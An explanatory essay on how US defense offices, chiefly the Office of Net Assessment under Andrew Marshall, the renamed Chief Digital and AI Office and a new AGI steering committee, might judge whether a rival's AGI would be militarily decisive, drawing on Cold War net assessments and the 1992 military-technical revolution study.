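# How the Pentagon assesses the long-range military effects of AI: the Office of Net Assessment, the Chief Digital and AI Office and the question of AGI

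## Net assessment, military revolutions and the question of decisive AI

Some US Defense Department staff study how war might change over the coming decades. For about half a century, the best known of them worked in the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small office founded in 1973 that compared American military power with that of rivals and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Since 2022 the department has also had a Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to speed the adoption of data tools and AI. In December 2025 Congress ordered a third body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, made up of senior defense officials. It is to study advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

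If a rival state came close to building AGI, the secretary of defense would want to know, early enough to act, whether it would decide a war or a competition lasting decades. Who is responsible for telling him?

The offices' names are a poor guide, and lately a worse one. On November 13, 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Researchers normally keep the word "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that go beyond human-level general intelligence, so the new name could suggest that the Pentagon now has an office for exactly this question. It does not. The change follows an executive order of September 29, in which President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the order gives the new term the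 same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the label marks no new technical milestone. The mission is the old one too: Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes it as putting tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". The older name still stands in the defense policy act and in the office's charter. (The department has a second name as well. Since September 2025 it has styled itself the Department of War, though only Congress can change the legal name.)

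### Four meanings of "assessment"

A bigger source of confusion is the word "assessment", which officials and legislators use for at least four kinds of work.

One is testing, which finds out whether a model that the department owns or might buy performs well enough to use. Congress ordered a good deal of this in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Section 1533 creates a team for "model assessment", led by the head of the CDAO. The team must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Its framework has to cover performance standards, testing procedures, security and the department's ethical principles for AI, according to the Congressional Research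 Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). For a language model that condenses intelligence reports, for example, testers might count its errors, try to break into it, and then say whether an analyst may rely on it. Their finding would concern only that product and would not depend on whether China had a better one.

Intelligence agencies, by contrast, estimate what a rival has. The Cold War's "missile gap" is the classic example of how hard this is. In the late 1950s American agencies expected the Soviet Union to field hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. The equivalent for AI would be estimating how many advanced chips a Chinese laboratory owns, or how good its unreleased models are.

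Technology forecasting need not consider a rival. A forecaster might measure how long a task AI systems can finish without help, plot the trend over several years, and project when they will be able to run a research project lasting months. This produces a date, usually with a wide margin of error, but does not show which country would gain or whether any country's armed forces could use such systems once they existed.

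Net assessment is the fourth kind of work and the least familiar. The Department of Defense directive *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), which set out the job of ONA's head until a new version replaced it in 2020, defines net assessment as "the comparative analysis of military, technological, political, economic, and other factors" that govern nations' relative strength. The "net" is the result of setting one side's strengths and weaknesses against the other's. Under the directive, the purpose is to find problems and opportunities that deserve senior officials' attention. A net assessment is therefore a diagnosis that informs strategy but does not prescribe a programme.

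ONA's work on China in the 1990s is a good example. Most of Washington then expected China to become a cooperative member of the international order as it grew richer. ONA's analysts looked at what the Chinese leadership wanted and concluded that it meant to build the capabilities to overturn that order. This account comes from *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article argues for saving the office and picks a case that reflects well on it, but the case does show that the analysts were asking about China's intentions, which they could not have learned from a count of its missiles in 1995.

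The differences among the four kinds of work are clearest when all four bear on one event. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is thought to be a year from AGI. Testers could tell the secretary how well the American models already in service perform, intelligence officers how solid the report about the laboratory is, and forecasters whether a year is believable and how far ahead or behind American companies are likely to be. Net assessment would address what the Chinese armed forces could do with such a system that they cannot do now, how quickly they could reorganize to do it, which American weaknesses it would expose, and what the United States could do in reply. It would draw on the other three kinds of work, but their findings alone would not answer these questions.

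The last step tends to go missing for an organizational reason. Intelligence agencies mostly study foreigners and testers study American equipment, so somebody has to compare the two. The 2009 directive made a small, practical provision for this by telling the director of net assessment to support a library holding both all-source intelligence and "friendly force data", meaning data on the forces of the United States and its partners.

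### Military revolutions and decisive advantage

A military revolution, also called a revolution in military affairs, is a large jump in military effectiveness that comes when armed forces combine new technology with new concepts of fighting and new organizations. All three are necessary. In May 1940 the Allies had more tanks in the west than Germany did, and some were better armored. But the Germans had put their tanks into divisions built around them, fitted them with radios, and worked out how to move fast with air support, and they defeated France in six weeks.

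Under this definition, an AI system, however capable, is only one part of a military revolution. A country could develop AGI first and still not achieve such a revolution if its commanders used the system only to speed up their existing staff work.

AGI is harder to define. The definition given above, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, is close to the common one. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes AGI as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. Section 1535 of the NDAA, which creates the AI Futures Steering Committee, uses the term several times without defining it, although it defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to an earlier act. Officials using a strict definition could therefore report that no adversary is near AGI, while others using a looser one could look at the same laboratory and report that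 an adversary already has it. The definition above and Lawfare's both concern cognitive work in general, so they leave open how much AGI would add to the fighting power of a country that still needs ships, shells and trained crews.

An advantage is strategically decisive if it lasts, rivals cannot offset it, and it therefore settles the outcome of a war or a long competition. People who use the phrase often mean quite different things by it.

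People who call AI decisive may be thinking of a weapon so powerful that its holder can win outright before anyone else has it. The atomic bomb comes closest, but even it was decisive only briefly. The United States used it against Japan in August 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, and four years of American monopoly had not settled the rivalry between them. Anyone assessing a supposedly decisive weapon has to ask how long the monopoly will last and whether the holder would use the weapon in that time.

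With an enduring lead, by contrast, both sides have the technology and one stays ahead. American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones for most of the Cold War, which made them harder to find and better at finding others. This advantage was very valuable, and the Soviet navy spent heavily to cope with it, but it did not decide the Cold War. An assessor looks at how fast the rival is closing the gap and whether the lead brings advantages in other areas.

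Power can also shift gradually, without a single breakthrough. China's rise since the 1990s is the obvious example. Such a shift can settle a long competition without a war, and it is easy to miss because little seems to happen in any one year. AI could cause a shift like this if it mainly affected economic growth, with military strength following years later.

The 1940 campaign shows why a military revolution should be distinguished from a decisive advantage. Germany went through the revolution first and won the campaign with it, but by 1943 the Soviet army was massing tanks in much the same way, and Germany lost the war. A rival's military revolution would alarm any secretary of defense, but he would still have to ask whether the United States could copy or blunt it in time. Published analyses disagree about whether AGI would be decisive or would be a revolution that other countries could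 copy or blunt.

### Who answers to whom

The secretary of defense, at present Pete Hegseth, runs the department and answers to the president. The deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, is second in command and handles much of the daily management. Below them are the under secretaries, each with a staff and a field of responsibility. The two most relevant here are the under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, who deals with strategy and relations with other countries, and the under secretary for research and engineering, who deals with new technology. A memo of October 2025 reshuffled the officials who report to Colby, according to Inside Defense's *DOD chart mapping policy shop reorganization* (2025).

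Alongside this civilian hierarchy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff serve as advisers. They are a chairman, a vice chairman, and the heads of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau. Orders to forces in the field go from the president through the secretary to the commanders of the operational commands. The chairman prepares his own net assessments, and the 2009 directive had the director of net assessment advise on them.

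The three bodies sit at different points in this structure, and two of them have moved. Under the 2009 directive, ONA's director reported directly to the secretary and the deputy secretary. The head of the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now comes under research and engineering, a change that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls "an effective demotion". The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the AI Futures Steering Committee. Its members under section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), include the under secretary for research and engineering but not the under secretary for policy, though Hegseth may add anyone he chooses.

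The main dates are these:

- 1973: Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger agree to set up ONA, and Andrew Marshall becomes its first director.
- 1992: ONA completes an assessment of a coming military revolution.
- 2022: The CDAO begins work.
- 2025: On March 13 Hegseth orders ONA closed, in a memo that Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025) made public. On August 14 Feinberg moves the CDAO. ONA reportedly returns in October with lower standing, and the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment* adds that it came back with a smaller budget. On December 18 section 1535 becomes law.
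- 2026: April 1 is the deadline for setting up the steering committee. In November the CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office.

### What an office would need

For any of these bodies to be the answer to the secretary's question, it would have to pass a test with three parts.

The question has to be in the office's written mandate, as a duty assigned by a statute, directive or order rather than a topic the office is free to take up. The two can be hard to tell apart. The 2009 directive told the director of net assessment to compare the trends and future prospects of American military power with those of other countries to identify emerging threats. AGI in a rival's hands would certainly fit that description, but the directive left the choice of subjects largely open, and a director who never looked at AI could still have been doing the job as written. A mandate can also mention AGI by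 name but assign a different task, such as forecasting its arrival.

The body also needs staff and access. A net assessment of AGI would take secret intelligence about the rival, data on American forces and plans, close knowledge of the newest models, including ones that companies have not released, and people with months to spend on it. ONA had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, by CNAS's account, so neither needs to be large. But a mandate on paper does not guarantee any staff at all. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still included the 2020 directive on the director of net assessment in the summer of 2026, more than a year after Hegseth had ordered the office's employees to other jobs.

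The last question is who must receive an assessment and how many other officials can alter it on the way. ONA sent its findings directly to the department's leaders so that the bureaucracy could not block them or water them down. An office two levels lower has to get an unwelcome conclusion past an under secretary whose budgets and programs may be at stake. Section 1535 requires the deputy secretary to send the steering committee's findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, and to publish the unclassified part, but it does not require anyone to send them to the secretary.

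## How the Office of Net Assessment worked under Andrew Marshall

Andrew Marshall ran ONA for 41 years, from October 1973 to January 2015, and largely defined what the Pentagon came to mean by net assessment. He was an economist who had spent more than two decades at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began by advising the Air Force. His office is the closest the department has come to having a body that could have taken up a question like the one about AGI. Whether it could have answered well depends on what it was formally assigned to do, how its analysts reached their judgments, and whether anyone outside could check them.

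### From the White House to the Pentagon

*Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) traces net assessment to the 1950s, when a small group under the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, simulated a nuclear war with the Soviet Union each year and reported the damage to President Eisenhower. After the January 1956 report, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that about 65 percent of Americans would need medical care and that most of them would have no way to get it. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, thought the group duplicated work by his own staff and the Joint Chiefs, and the Johnson administration shut it down in 1965.

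US and Soviet forces soon became harder to compare. In 1956 the United States had 35 strategic launchers (heavy bombers and long-range missiles) for every Soviet one. By 1970 the Soviet Union had slightly more launchers, though the United States still had 2.7 times as many warheads on its launchers. Watts (2017), who served two tours in ONA, gives these figures in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* and warns that such counts are very crude. President Nixon, meanwhile, was unhappy with the CIA's reporting on Soviet forces. James Schlesinger, then a White House budget official, reviewed the intelligence agencies for him in March 1971 and found serious faults. That November Nixon created a Net Assessment Group at the NSC, headed by Marshall, to help Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser.

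In a memo of August 16, 1972, Marshall described what he thought net assessment should be. Analysts should compare the two countries' weapons, forces and policies, as well as their doctrine, training, logistics, design habits and purchasing practices. They should look for places where either side was inefficient or had an advantage. Watts, who quotes the memo at length, finds that this conception did not change substantially before Marshall left the Pentagon.

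Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that nobody had properly defined net assessment and that civilians should not be making military assessments. By Marshall's summary, Moorer was the only senior official consulted who disagreed. Kissinger went ahead in 1973 with *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, which set up a standing committee drawn from the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Finished assessments would go to an interagency committee for review. The first order, *National Security Study Memorandum 186*, went out on September 1, 1973, and called for a comparison of what it cost each country to produce, maintain and operate similar forces.

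This arrangement barely started, because Schlesinger, who had become secretary of defense that summer, wanted the function for himself. He and Marshall were close friends from RAND. Kissinger gave way, and in October Marshall moved with his small staff to the Pentagon, where a directive of December 1971 had already created the post of director. There he wrote mainly for the secretary, whereas an interagency paper has to survive comments from every agency on the committee. Marshall had wanted something like this, and earlier in 1973 he had warned that net assessment could get stuck in the department's turf quarrels without a focal point in the secretary's immediate office.

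### The charge on paper

Department of Defense Directive 5111.11 sets out the director's formal duties. The 2009 version required the director to assess American and foreign capabilities by theater, region, function or mission, to assess particular weapons and tactics, and to represent the secretary of defense when the National Security Council made national assessments. He could analyze policy and strategy on request or when he judged it necessary, and he could ask the rest of the department for the reports he needed. The department issued the current version on April 14, 2020, by which time it had a statute to follow.

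That statute is section 904 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015* (2014). It requires the secretary to "establish and maintain an independent organization" that makes net assessments. The organization's head must report to the secretary "without intervening authority" and may give the secretary views without anyone else's approval. The 2009 directive had also made the director answerable to the deputy secretary, but the statute does not.

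Congress had reason to specify the office's reporting line, which had changed several times. The Office of Net Assessment's *OSD* (2001), a briefing book for the incoming Bush administration, records that Marshall had sometimes reported directly to the secretary and sometimes through the under secretary for policy. In 1999 a reorganization put the office under the National Defense University. At the start of 2001 Marshall answered to the university's president on administrative matters and to the secretary, through the under secretary, on everything else. By 2009 he again reported directly to the secretary. In December 2013 Secretary Chuck Hagel announced that he would move the office under the policy staff.

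A month later three senators, Mark Warner, John Cornyn and Tim Kaine, introduced a bill titled *To establish the Office of Net Assessment within the Department of Defense* (2014). Section 904 uses much of the bill's wording and keeps the office's direct line to the secretary, but it omits a separate budget line for the office and a rule that the secretary could not delegate supervision of it. Section 904 requires the secretary to have such an organization but sets no minimum for its staff or funding. It mentions no particular technology, so it leaves the director as much freedom on AGI as the directive did.

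### How an assessment came together

Marshall never wrote a manual. He compared a net assessment to a doctoral dissertation, in which the student has to find something new and no recipe will produce it. He left his analysts to work out for themselves how to proceed, and many of them found this frustrating. The nearest he came to instructions was a memo on format in November 1976. Drawing on that memo and on later assessments, Watts gives the usual outline:

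- the basic assessment, in light of what each side wants
- long-term trends and the main asymmetries between the two sides
- the largest uncertainties
- strategic problems or opportunities that are starting to appear

An analyst began with a competition, which could be a region or a kind of warfare. In the mid-1970s there were four main ones: strategic nuclear forces, the armies facing each other in Central Europe, the navies, and American and Soviet military investment. The analyst then had to say what each side was trying to achieve, which was often hardest for the American side. Everyone agreed that American nuclear weapons were meant to deter nuclear war, but it was much less clear what else they should accomplish now that the Soviet Union had as many launchers. In 1973 Marshall had reduced what senior officials needed to know to four questions: whether the United States had a problem,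 how big it was, whether it was getting worse or better, and what was causing it.

ONA traced trends as far back as was useful. Its assessment of the European balance, issued in March 1978, started from 1965. It used weighted unit values, which score each weapon by type and quality and add up the scores for the whole force. On this measure, NATO's ground forces in Central Europe grew by 42 percent between 1965 and 1977, while those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, grew by 69 percent. The Pact's advantage rose from 1.5:1 to 1.85:1. Everybody already knew that the Pact was ahead, but the longer series showed that its lead was growing.

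Watts doubts that force ratios explain much about who wins. One of his examples is a 1983 test of a new long-range air-to-air missile, in which pilots flew more than 10,000 simulated sorties. Most people expected the missile to dominate the fighting, but the pilots on the enemy side worked out its range from unclassified sources and turned away hard whenever a radar was tracking them. The test's analysts concluded that knowing where everyone was mattered more than which aircraft or missile a pilot had. Marshall had made a similar point about armies in a 1966 RAND paper, using the German victory of 1940 as his example.

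The analysts also looked at doctrine and at how each side's bureaucracy usually behaved. The Soviet Union had long spent heavily on defending its own territory against bombers. One question was whether Soviet planners would keep doing so if the United States built the B-1 bomber, since rubles spent on radars and interceptors in Siberia could not be spent on tanks for Germany. In a net assessment, an "asymmetry" is a difference between the two sides that one of them might use, and it can come from an organization's habits as easily as from a piece of equipment.

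Analysts built scenarios set 20 to 25 years in the future to see where the trends could lead, and tested them in war games. According to Skypek, a basic game has a Blue team for the United States and its allies, a Red team for the adversary, and a Control team that referees. The games served partly to guard against mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that a rival sees the world as you do.

Marshall's 1972 memo ruled out recommendations on the size or structure of forces, and the paper behind Kissinger's 1973 decision gave the main purpose of net assessment as "diagnosis". The limit was understandable, because an office that argued for particular weapons would have become another competitor for the budget. The armed services, already reluctant to give a civilian office assessments critical of their own forces, would then have had even more reason to withhold them. But a diagnosis could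 come close to a recommendation, as when an analyst reported an opportunity to keep the Soviet Union spending on air defense, which was nearly an argument for the B-1 bomber.

It is also hard to tell what effect a diagnosis had. Watts links the worsening ratio in Europe to the "offset strategy" that Bill Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, began in 1977. Perry wanted stealth aircraft, precision weapons and satellite navigation to make up for the Soviet advantage in numbers, and this became one of the most important American defense programs of the period. The trend may well have influenced Perry, but the finished European assessment cannot have prompted the strategy, because ONA did not issue it until March 1978.

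### The Soviet defense burden

ONA's longest argument, mostly with the CIA, was over the Soviet Union's defense burden, the share of its economy that it spent on its military. Nobody in Washington believed the defense budget that Moscow published, so the CIA counted Soviet troops and weapons, estimated what each would cost in rubles, and divided the total by an estimate of Soviet gross national product (GNP).

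For years the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent 6 to 8 percent of its GNP on defense. In 1976 it raised the estimate to 11 to 13 percent, mainly because it had learned that the weapons it already knew about cost the Soviet economy far more rubles than it had thought. By the mid-1980s the estimate was 15 to 17 percent, while the United States was spending about 6 percent of its GNP on defense.

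Marshall thought even the revised figures were too low. He suspected that the CIA was missing indirect costs, such as spare factory capacity held ready for war and subsidies to allies. He also thought the agency overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, partly because it overvalued shoddy goods, an argument that the émigré economist Igor Birman and others were making. According to Watts, ONA's work on military investment paid increasing attention to the size of the Soviet economy and the military burden on it from around 1979. Marshall came to believe that military spending, including indirect costs, took up more than 20 percent of the Soviet economy, and possibly 30 percent or more.

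Rough arithmetic shows how the two complaints combine. In the mid-1980s the CIA put Soviet GNP at about 55 percent of American GNP. If American GNP is 100, a 16 percent burden means Soviet military spending of 8.8. If the Soviet economy was really only 35, the same spending is a burden of 25 percent, and adding 2 for indirect costs that the agency missed raises it to 31 percent. The 35 and the 2 are invented for illustration, but they show that a dispute about consumer goods and factory statistics could nearly double the estimated burden without any change in the estimate of Soviet forces.

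The dispute was never fully settled. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev said that military spending took 18 percent of national income, but this doesn't show that the CIA's figure was too low. Soviet "national income" left out most services, so the same spending would be a smaller share of GNP. Soviet planners also set prices by decree, which makes any exact percentage doubtful. Marshall was right that the CIA's early estimate was too low, but nobody has shown that his own number was right. The CIA's public reports had traced the Soviet economy's slowdown since the mid-1970s, so the agency was not telling policymakers that the economy was healthy.

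Some people in Washington took the 1976 doubling of the estimated Soviet military burden as proof that the Soviet Union was arming with unusual determination, and so as a reason for alarm. It could equally mean that Soviet industry was inefficient and the country under strain, and Marshall leaned on this second reading. A rival spending 7 percent of a growing economy can keep up an arms race indefinitely, but one spending 25 percent of a stagnant economy will find it harder to keep up over time. Against such a rival, it makes sense to choose weapons that are cheap to build and expensive to counter.

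Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, took up this way of thinking in 1986 under the name "competitive strategies". It is unclear how much credit ONA deserves. *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, a thesis based on primary documents and interviews with former officials, ranks Weinberger's years among those when the office had the least influence. Reagan's military buildup had also begun in 1981, for several reasons largely unrelated to estimates of Soviet GNP.

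### Staff, contractors and the secretary's ear

The Office of Net Assessment did all this with a very small staff. In January 2001 it listed 15 employees, including four military officers who worked as analysts, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Its budget was about $8.6 million a year and had been rising slowly. By 2025 the budget had more than doubled, while the staff was about the same size.

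Most of the money went to outside contractors, who wrote studies that the staff used in its own assessments. This let a dozen people cover subjects as far apart as Russian demography and undersea warfare, and bring in a specialist for six months without hiring one permanently. The quality of the work therefore depended on the choice of contractors, and some contracts later caused the office serious trouble. ONA also ran a summer study that brought together academics, think-tank researchers, people from industry and congressional staff. Around 2000 these groups were working on strategies for dealing with the growing power of Asian countries. The office also coordinated the development of a large computer model that several defense organizations used to simulate whole wars.

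The office's access to information was less certain than the directive suggests. Skypek writes that data on American forces could be imprecise or out of date, and that the armed services were sometimes reluctant to share assessments that made them look bad. A director who had the secretary of defense's support could overcome these common obstacles more easily.

The thesis finds that ONA had its greatest influence under Donald Rumsfeld and Harold Brown, secretaries in the 1970s, and its least under Weinberger and William Cohen. Cohen was in office when the 1999 reorganization moved Marshall's staff to the National Defense University. Rumsfeld returned as secretary in 2001, and the thesis finds parallels between ONA's work and the defense review that his department published that year. Presidents of both parties kept Marshall on throughout, even when his office had less influence.

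The secretary also decided which topics ONA spent its people and money on, according to the 2001 briefing book for the new administration. The book added that little of the work called for a decision in the next few months, because most of it concerned long-range issues. A secretary who never asked for the office's work could therefore go years without noticing that he was missing anything. In practice Marshall proposed many of the subjects himself. *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), perhaps the office's best-known study, grew out of his staff's reading of Soviet military writing in the 1970s.

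### Secrecy and the record

By ONA's own account in 2001, almost all its assessments were classified, with a few exceptions such as a 1999 summer study on Asia in 2025. Critics have emphasized this secrecy, which makes it hard to show when the office's predictions about events 20 years away were wrong. Former staff and friends tell outsiders about the judgments that held up, but outsiders cannot count the ones that did not. Few accounts of the office are neutral. Watts calls his own biography of Marshall "a sympathetic account". His co-author, Andrew Krepinevich, also worked in the office and wrote the CNAS article in its defense.

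Critics also argue that ONA inflated threats. Its job was to find emerging dangers, its contractors stood to gain from further studies, and war games set 20 years ahead tend to feature a strong enemy. Critics often made this charge in the early 2010s over Air-Sea Battle, a concept for fighting China that drew on ONA's war games and on work by a think tank it funded. Some Army and Marine officers saw the concept as an argument for buying more ships and aircraft at the expense of their own services, and civilian critics feared that planning for such a war would make it more likely.

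Defenders answer that the office needed secrecy to be candid. A secretary will not get frank judgments about American weaknesses if they are going to appear in the newspapers, and the services would have shared even less with the office. CNAS quotes Marshall as saying, "We're here to inform, not to please." Defenders also point to the office's early warning about China. They add that ONA diagnosed problems rather than forecasting events, so if it warned that China was building the means to challenge American power in Asia, and the Pentagon responded, the absence of a war would not prove the warning wrong.

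That warning was a success, but one case is little evidence of how often the office was right. The public evidence on whether the office inflated threats is mixed. The 1978 study stressed the Pact's growing numerical lead, a measure that tends to make the larger army look stronger than it is. The work on the Soviet military burden mostly did the opposite, since Marshall argued that the Soviet Union was poorer and under more strain than the CIA believed. Leaving the estimate of the Soviet economy at 55 percent of the American one would have been an easier way to alarm the secretary.

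Declassifying everything would help, but it would not settle whether the assessments were good. Watts's central argument is that no formula exists for choosing the right measure in this kind of analysis, so the choice always involves some personal judgment. Two fair-minded reviewers could disagree about the same assessment because one judged it on force ratios and the other on doctrine. Choosing a measure for AGI would be harder still, because there is no past war to check it against. Reviewers would have to argue over whether to use chips, model quality, the number of trained users or the speed at which an army can reorganize. Section 904, which became law a month before Marshall retired, protects the director's right to give the secretary his own view but does not provide for anyone to check later whether that view was correct.

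## The 1992 assessment of a coming military revolution

In July 1992 the Office of Net Assessment began circulating *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a study by Andrew Krepinevich, then Marshall's military assistant. Krepinevich thought that sensors, computers and accurate long-range weapons would change war over the next few decades as much as tanks and aircraft had between the world wars. The Pentagon would face a similar task in judging the military effects of AGI, because computing was also a general-purpose technology whose future uses in war were largely guesswork. More than thirty years later, much of what he wrote can be checked.

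### Soviet worries about American weapons

The idea was originally Soviet. By the late 1970s Soviet commanders thought that their long buildup in Central Europe had considerably reduced the threat from NATO. American research threatened to undo this gain. In 1978 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began Assault Breaker, a program in which an airborne radar would find armored columns far behind the front and missiles would release guided submunitions over them within minutes. By December 1982 tests in New Mexico had shown that this could work.

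Soviet theorists called such a system a reconnaissance-strike complex. According to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013), it combined precision munitions, wide-area sensors, and automated command that could link the two almost in real time. Soviet officers expected these systems to strike ten times deeper than armies had in the Second World War, and to destroy a target with a single shot 60 to 90 percent of the time. In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in the military newspaper *Red Star* that new technology would make conventional weapons at least ten times more destructive, with effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction. If he was right, NATO could stop a Soviet tank army without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet investment in tanks would lose much of its value.

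*Signs of a Revolution*, a 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits Ogarkov with inventing the term "revolution in military affairs" in 1982, but Soviet officers had been discussing the twentieth century's third such revolution since the mid-1970s. They traced the first to engines, aircraft and poison gas in the First World War and the second to nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

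Marshall, whose staff had been following this writing, later recalled finding it odd that the Americans were building the weapons while Soviet officers did most of the thinking about their implications. Since the Soviets seemed worried, his office concluded that it would be useful to invest more in these weapons and worry them further. In the mid-1980s, a working group that Marshall co-chaired judged that a major change in warfare was likely within twenty years. But he did not ask for a full assessment of whether the Soviet officers were right until the end of 1990, when he told Krepinevich to set aside his work on the military balance in Europe and take it on.

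Unlike the ONA analysts who had compared Soviet and American forces, Krepinevich used very little secret information, since most of the subject lay in the future, and relied on panels of experts from inside and outside the Defense Department. Marshall hoped the discussions would give people a shared vocabulary, and they ended in what he called a consensus that the Soviet writers were right. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ONA had convened the panels to discuss its own hypothesis.

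### The argument from the 1920s

Krepinevich expected the change to be gradual, perhaps taking several decades. He called it a revolution because of its size, not its speed. He thought forces that had gone through it might be ten or more times as effective as those of the previous 10 to 20 years.

The 1991 Gulf War was Krepinevich's main evidence that the change had begun. F-117 stealth aircraft flew only 2 percent of the sorties in the air campaign but struck 40 percent of the strategic targets. The war also showed that the change was incomplete. American forces needed nearly six months to link their systems together before the fighting, and they had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when nearby aircrews saw a missile launch. He compared the war to the battle of Cambrai in November 1917, when British tanks broke through the German line but the army could not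 hold the ground. If the comparison was right, the United States in 1992 was at about the same stage of a military revolution as armies had been in the early 1920s.

He then looked at how countries had used the 1920s and 1930s. Britain began with a lead in armored warfare. It had used tanks on a large scale before anyone else, and British writers such as J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart had described much of what Germany later did with them. But after the losses of the First World War, British leaders did not want to send another large army to the Continent, and their experiments with tanks remained marginal. Germany could not expect to stay out of a continental war, and it could not sustain another long one. The Treaty of Versailles had cut its army to 100,000 men and taken away its tanks and aircraft, so its officers had little old equipment to hold on to and good reason to think about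 what they would buy if they could.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier too, but the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft and the Royal Navy thought of carriers mainly as scouts for its battleships. American naval officers expected to fight across the Pacific, far from their bases, and they judged a carrier by the number of flights it could launch. Japan also saw what carriers could do, so neither it nor the United States dominated the war at sea as Germany dominated the land war from 1939 to 1942.

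In both cases several countries had the technology, and what separated them was their concepts and organizations, which depended in turn on the war each expected to fight. It followed that an American lead in sensors and guided weapons would not guarantee a lead in the new kind of warfare. Marshall drew this conclusion in a memorandum of August 1993, "Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions". He wrote that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach", but the passage that Lawrence (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*, picks out is about method. With no large threat in sight, Marshall thought, the most important thing for the next few years was to search for the right long-term changes in doctrine, concepts and organization. (Lawrence, a military historian, adds that he has always believed in an *evolution* in military affairs.)

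The study therefore ended with questions for managers rather than a list of weapons to buy. How could the department find the right innovations, perhaps through war games and experimental units? How could it protect the careers of officers who backed them? Could it buy small numbers of new weapons to test before writing firm requirements? What should allies do? In the cover memorandum, the Office of Net Assessment urged the recipient to read these pages in particular and asked for a meeting.

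The interwar cases are a weak basis for a forecast, because there are only a few of them and Krepinevich chose them knowing how the Second World War had turned out. Germany and the US Navy innovated because they had a pressing military problem. In 1992 the United States had just won a war, had no serious rival and was cutting its defense budget, so it looked more like Britain or France in 1919. Krepinevich recognized the resemblance, and found little sign that the American military was preparing for large-scale innovation.

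### What came true

Most of the people who have checked these forecasts in detail were close to those who made them. Watts, the former ONA analyst, was at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) by 2013, a Washington think tank that Krepinevich ran. These reviewers are still fairly frank about the forecasts' errors.

Krepinevich expected leading powers to build reconnaissance-strike complexes, and the United States did. Guided weapons made up less than 8 percent of the munitions American aircraft used in the 1991 campaign against Iraq, and more than 60 percent in 2003. Special operations forces later built a system that could find and strike individual al Qaeda and Taliban commanders in near real time.

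Long-range precision strike spread to other countries much more slowly than many American analysts in the 1990s had assumed. In 2013 Watts found that it was still nearly an American monopoly, because no other country had the same need to strike targets on the far side of the world, and because linking sensors, communications and weapons well enough to hit moving targets had proved extraordinarily difficult. Krepinevich had been more careful than many of his readers. He thought that the United States might extend its near monopoly for a while, though not indefinitely, and that rivals would find integrating many systems the hardest thing to copy. He also warned that an advantage resting on a single technology would probably be short-lived.

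His timing was less accurate. He thought the transition would take another 10 to 20 years, until 2002 to 2012, or longer. CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a review written under a Pentagon contract, estimated that the American services would have to adapt in 15 to 20 years, so the expected wait was about as long as it had been in 1992. The review also pointed out that the United States had so far used its guided weapons only against much weaker opponents, as Germany had used its tanks against Poland in 1939, so nobody knew what a war between two well-equipped sides would look like.

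Krepinevich wrote that war would become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", in which any target that an enemy could identify and track would probably be destroyed, even far behind the front. The war in Ukraine fits this closely. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* summarizes the view of the analyst Michael O'Hanlon that mass-produced drones have replaced artillery in the close fight and nearly ended unobserved movement along a static front of some 600 miles. But Krepinevich had in mind satellites, stealth aircraft and expensive missiles in the hands of the richest states. In Ukraine cheap drones do most of the killing, and he thought Ukraine was among the countries that might "perhaps" compete in the second rank.

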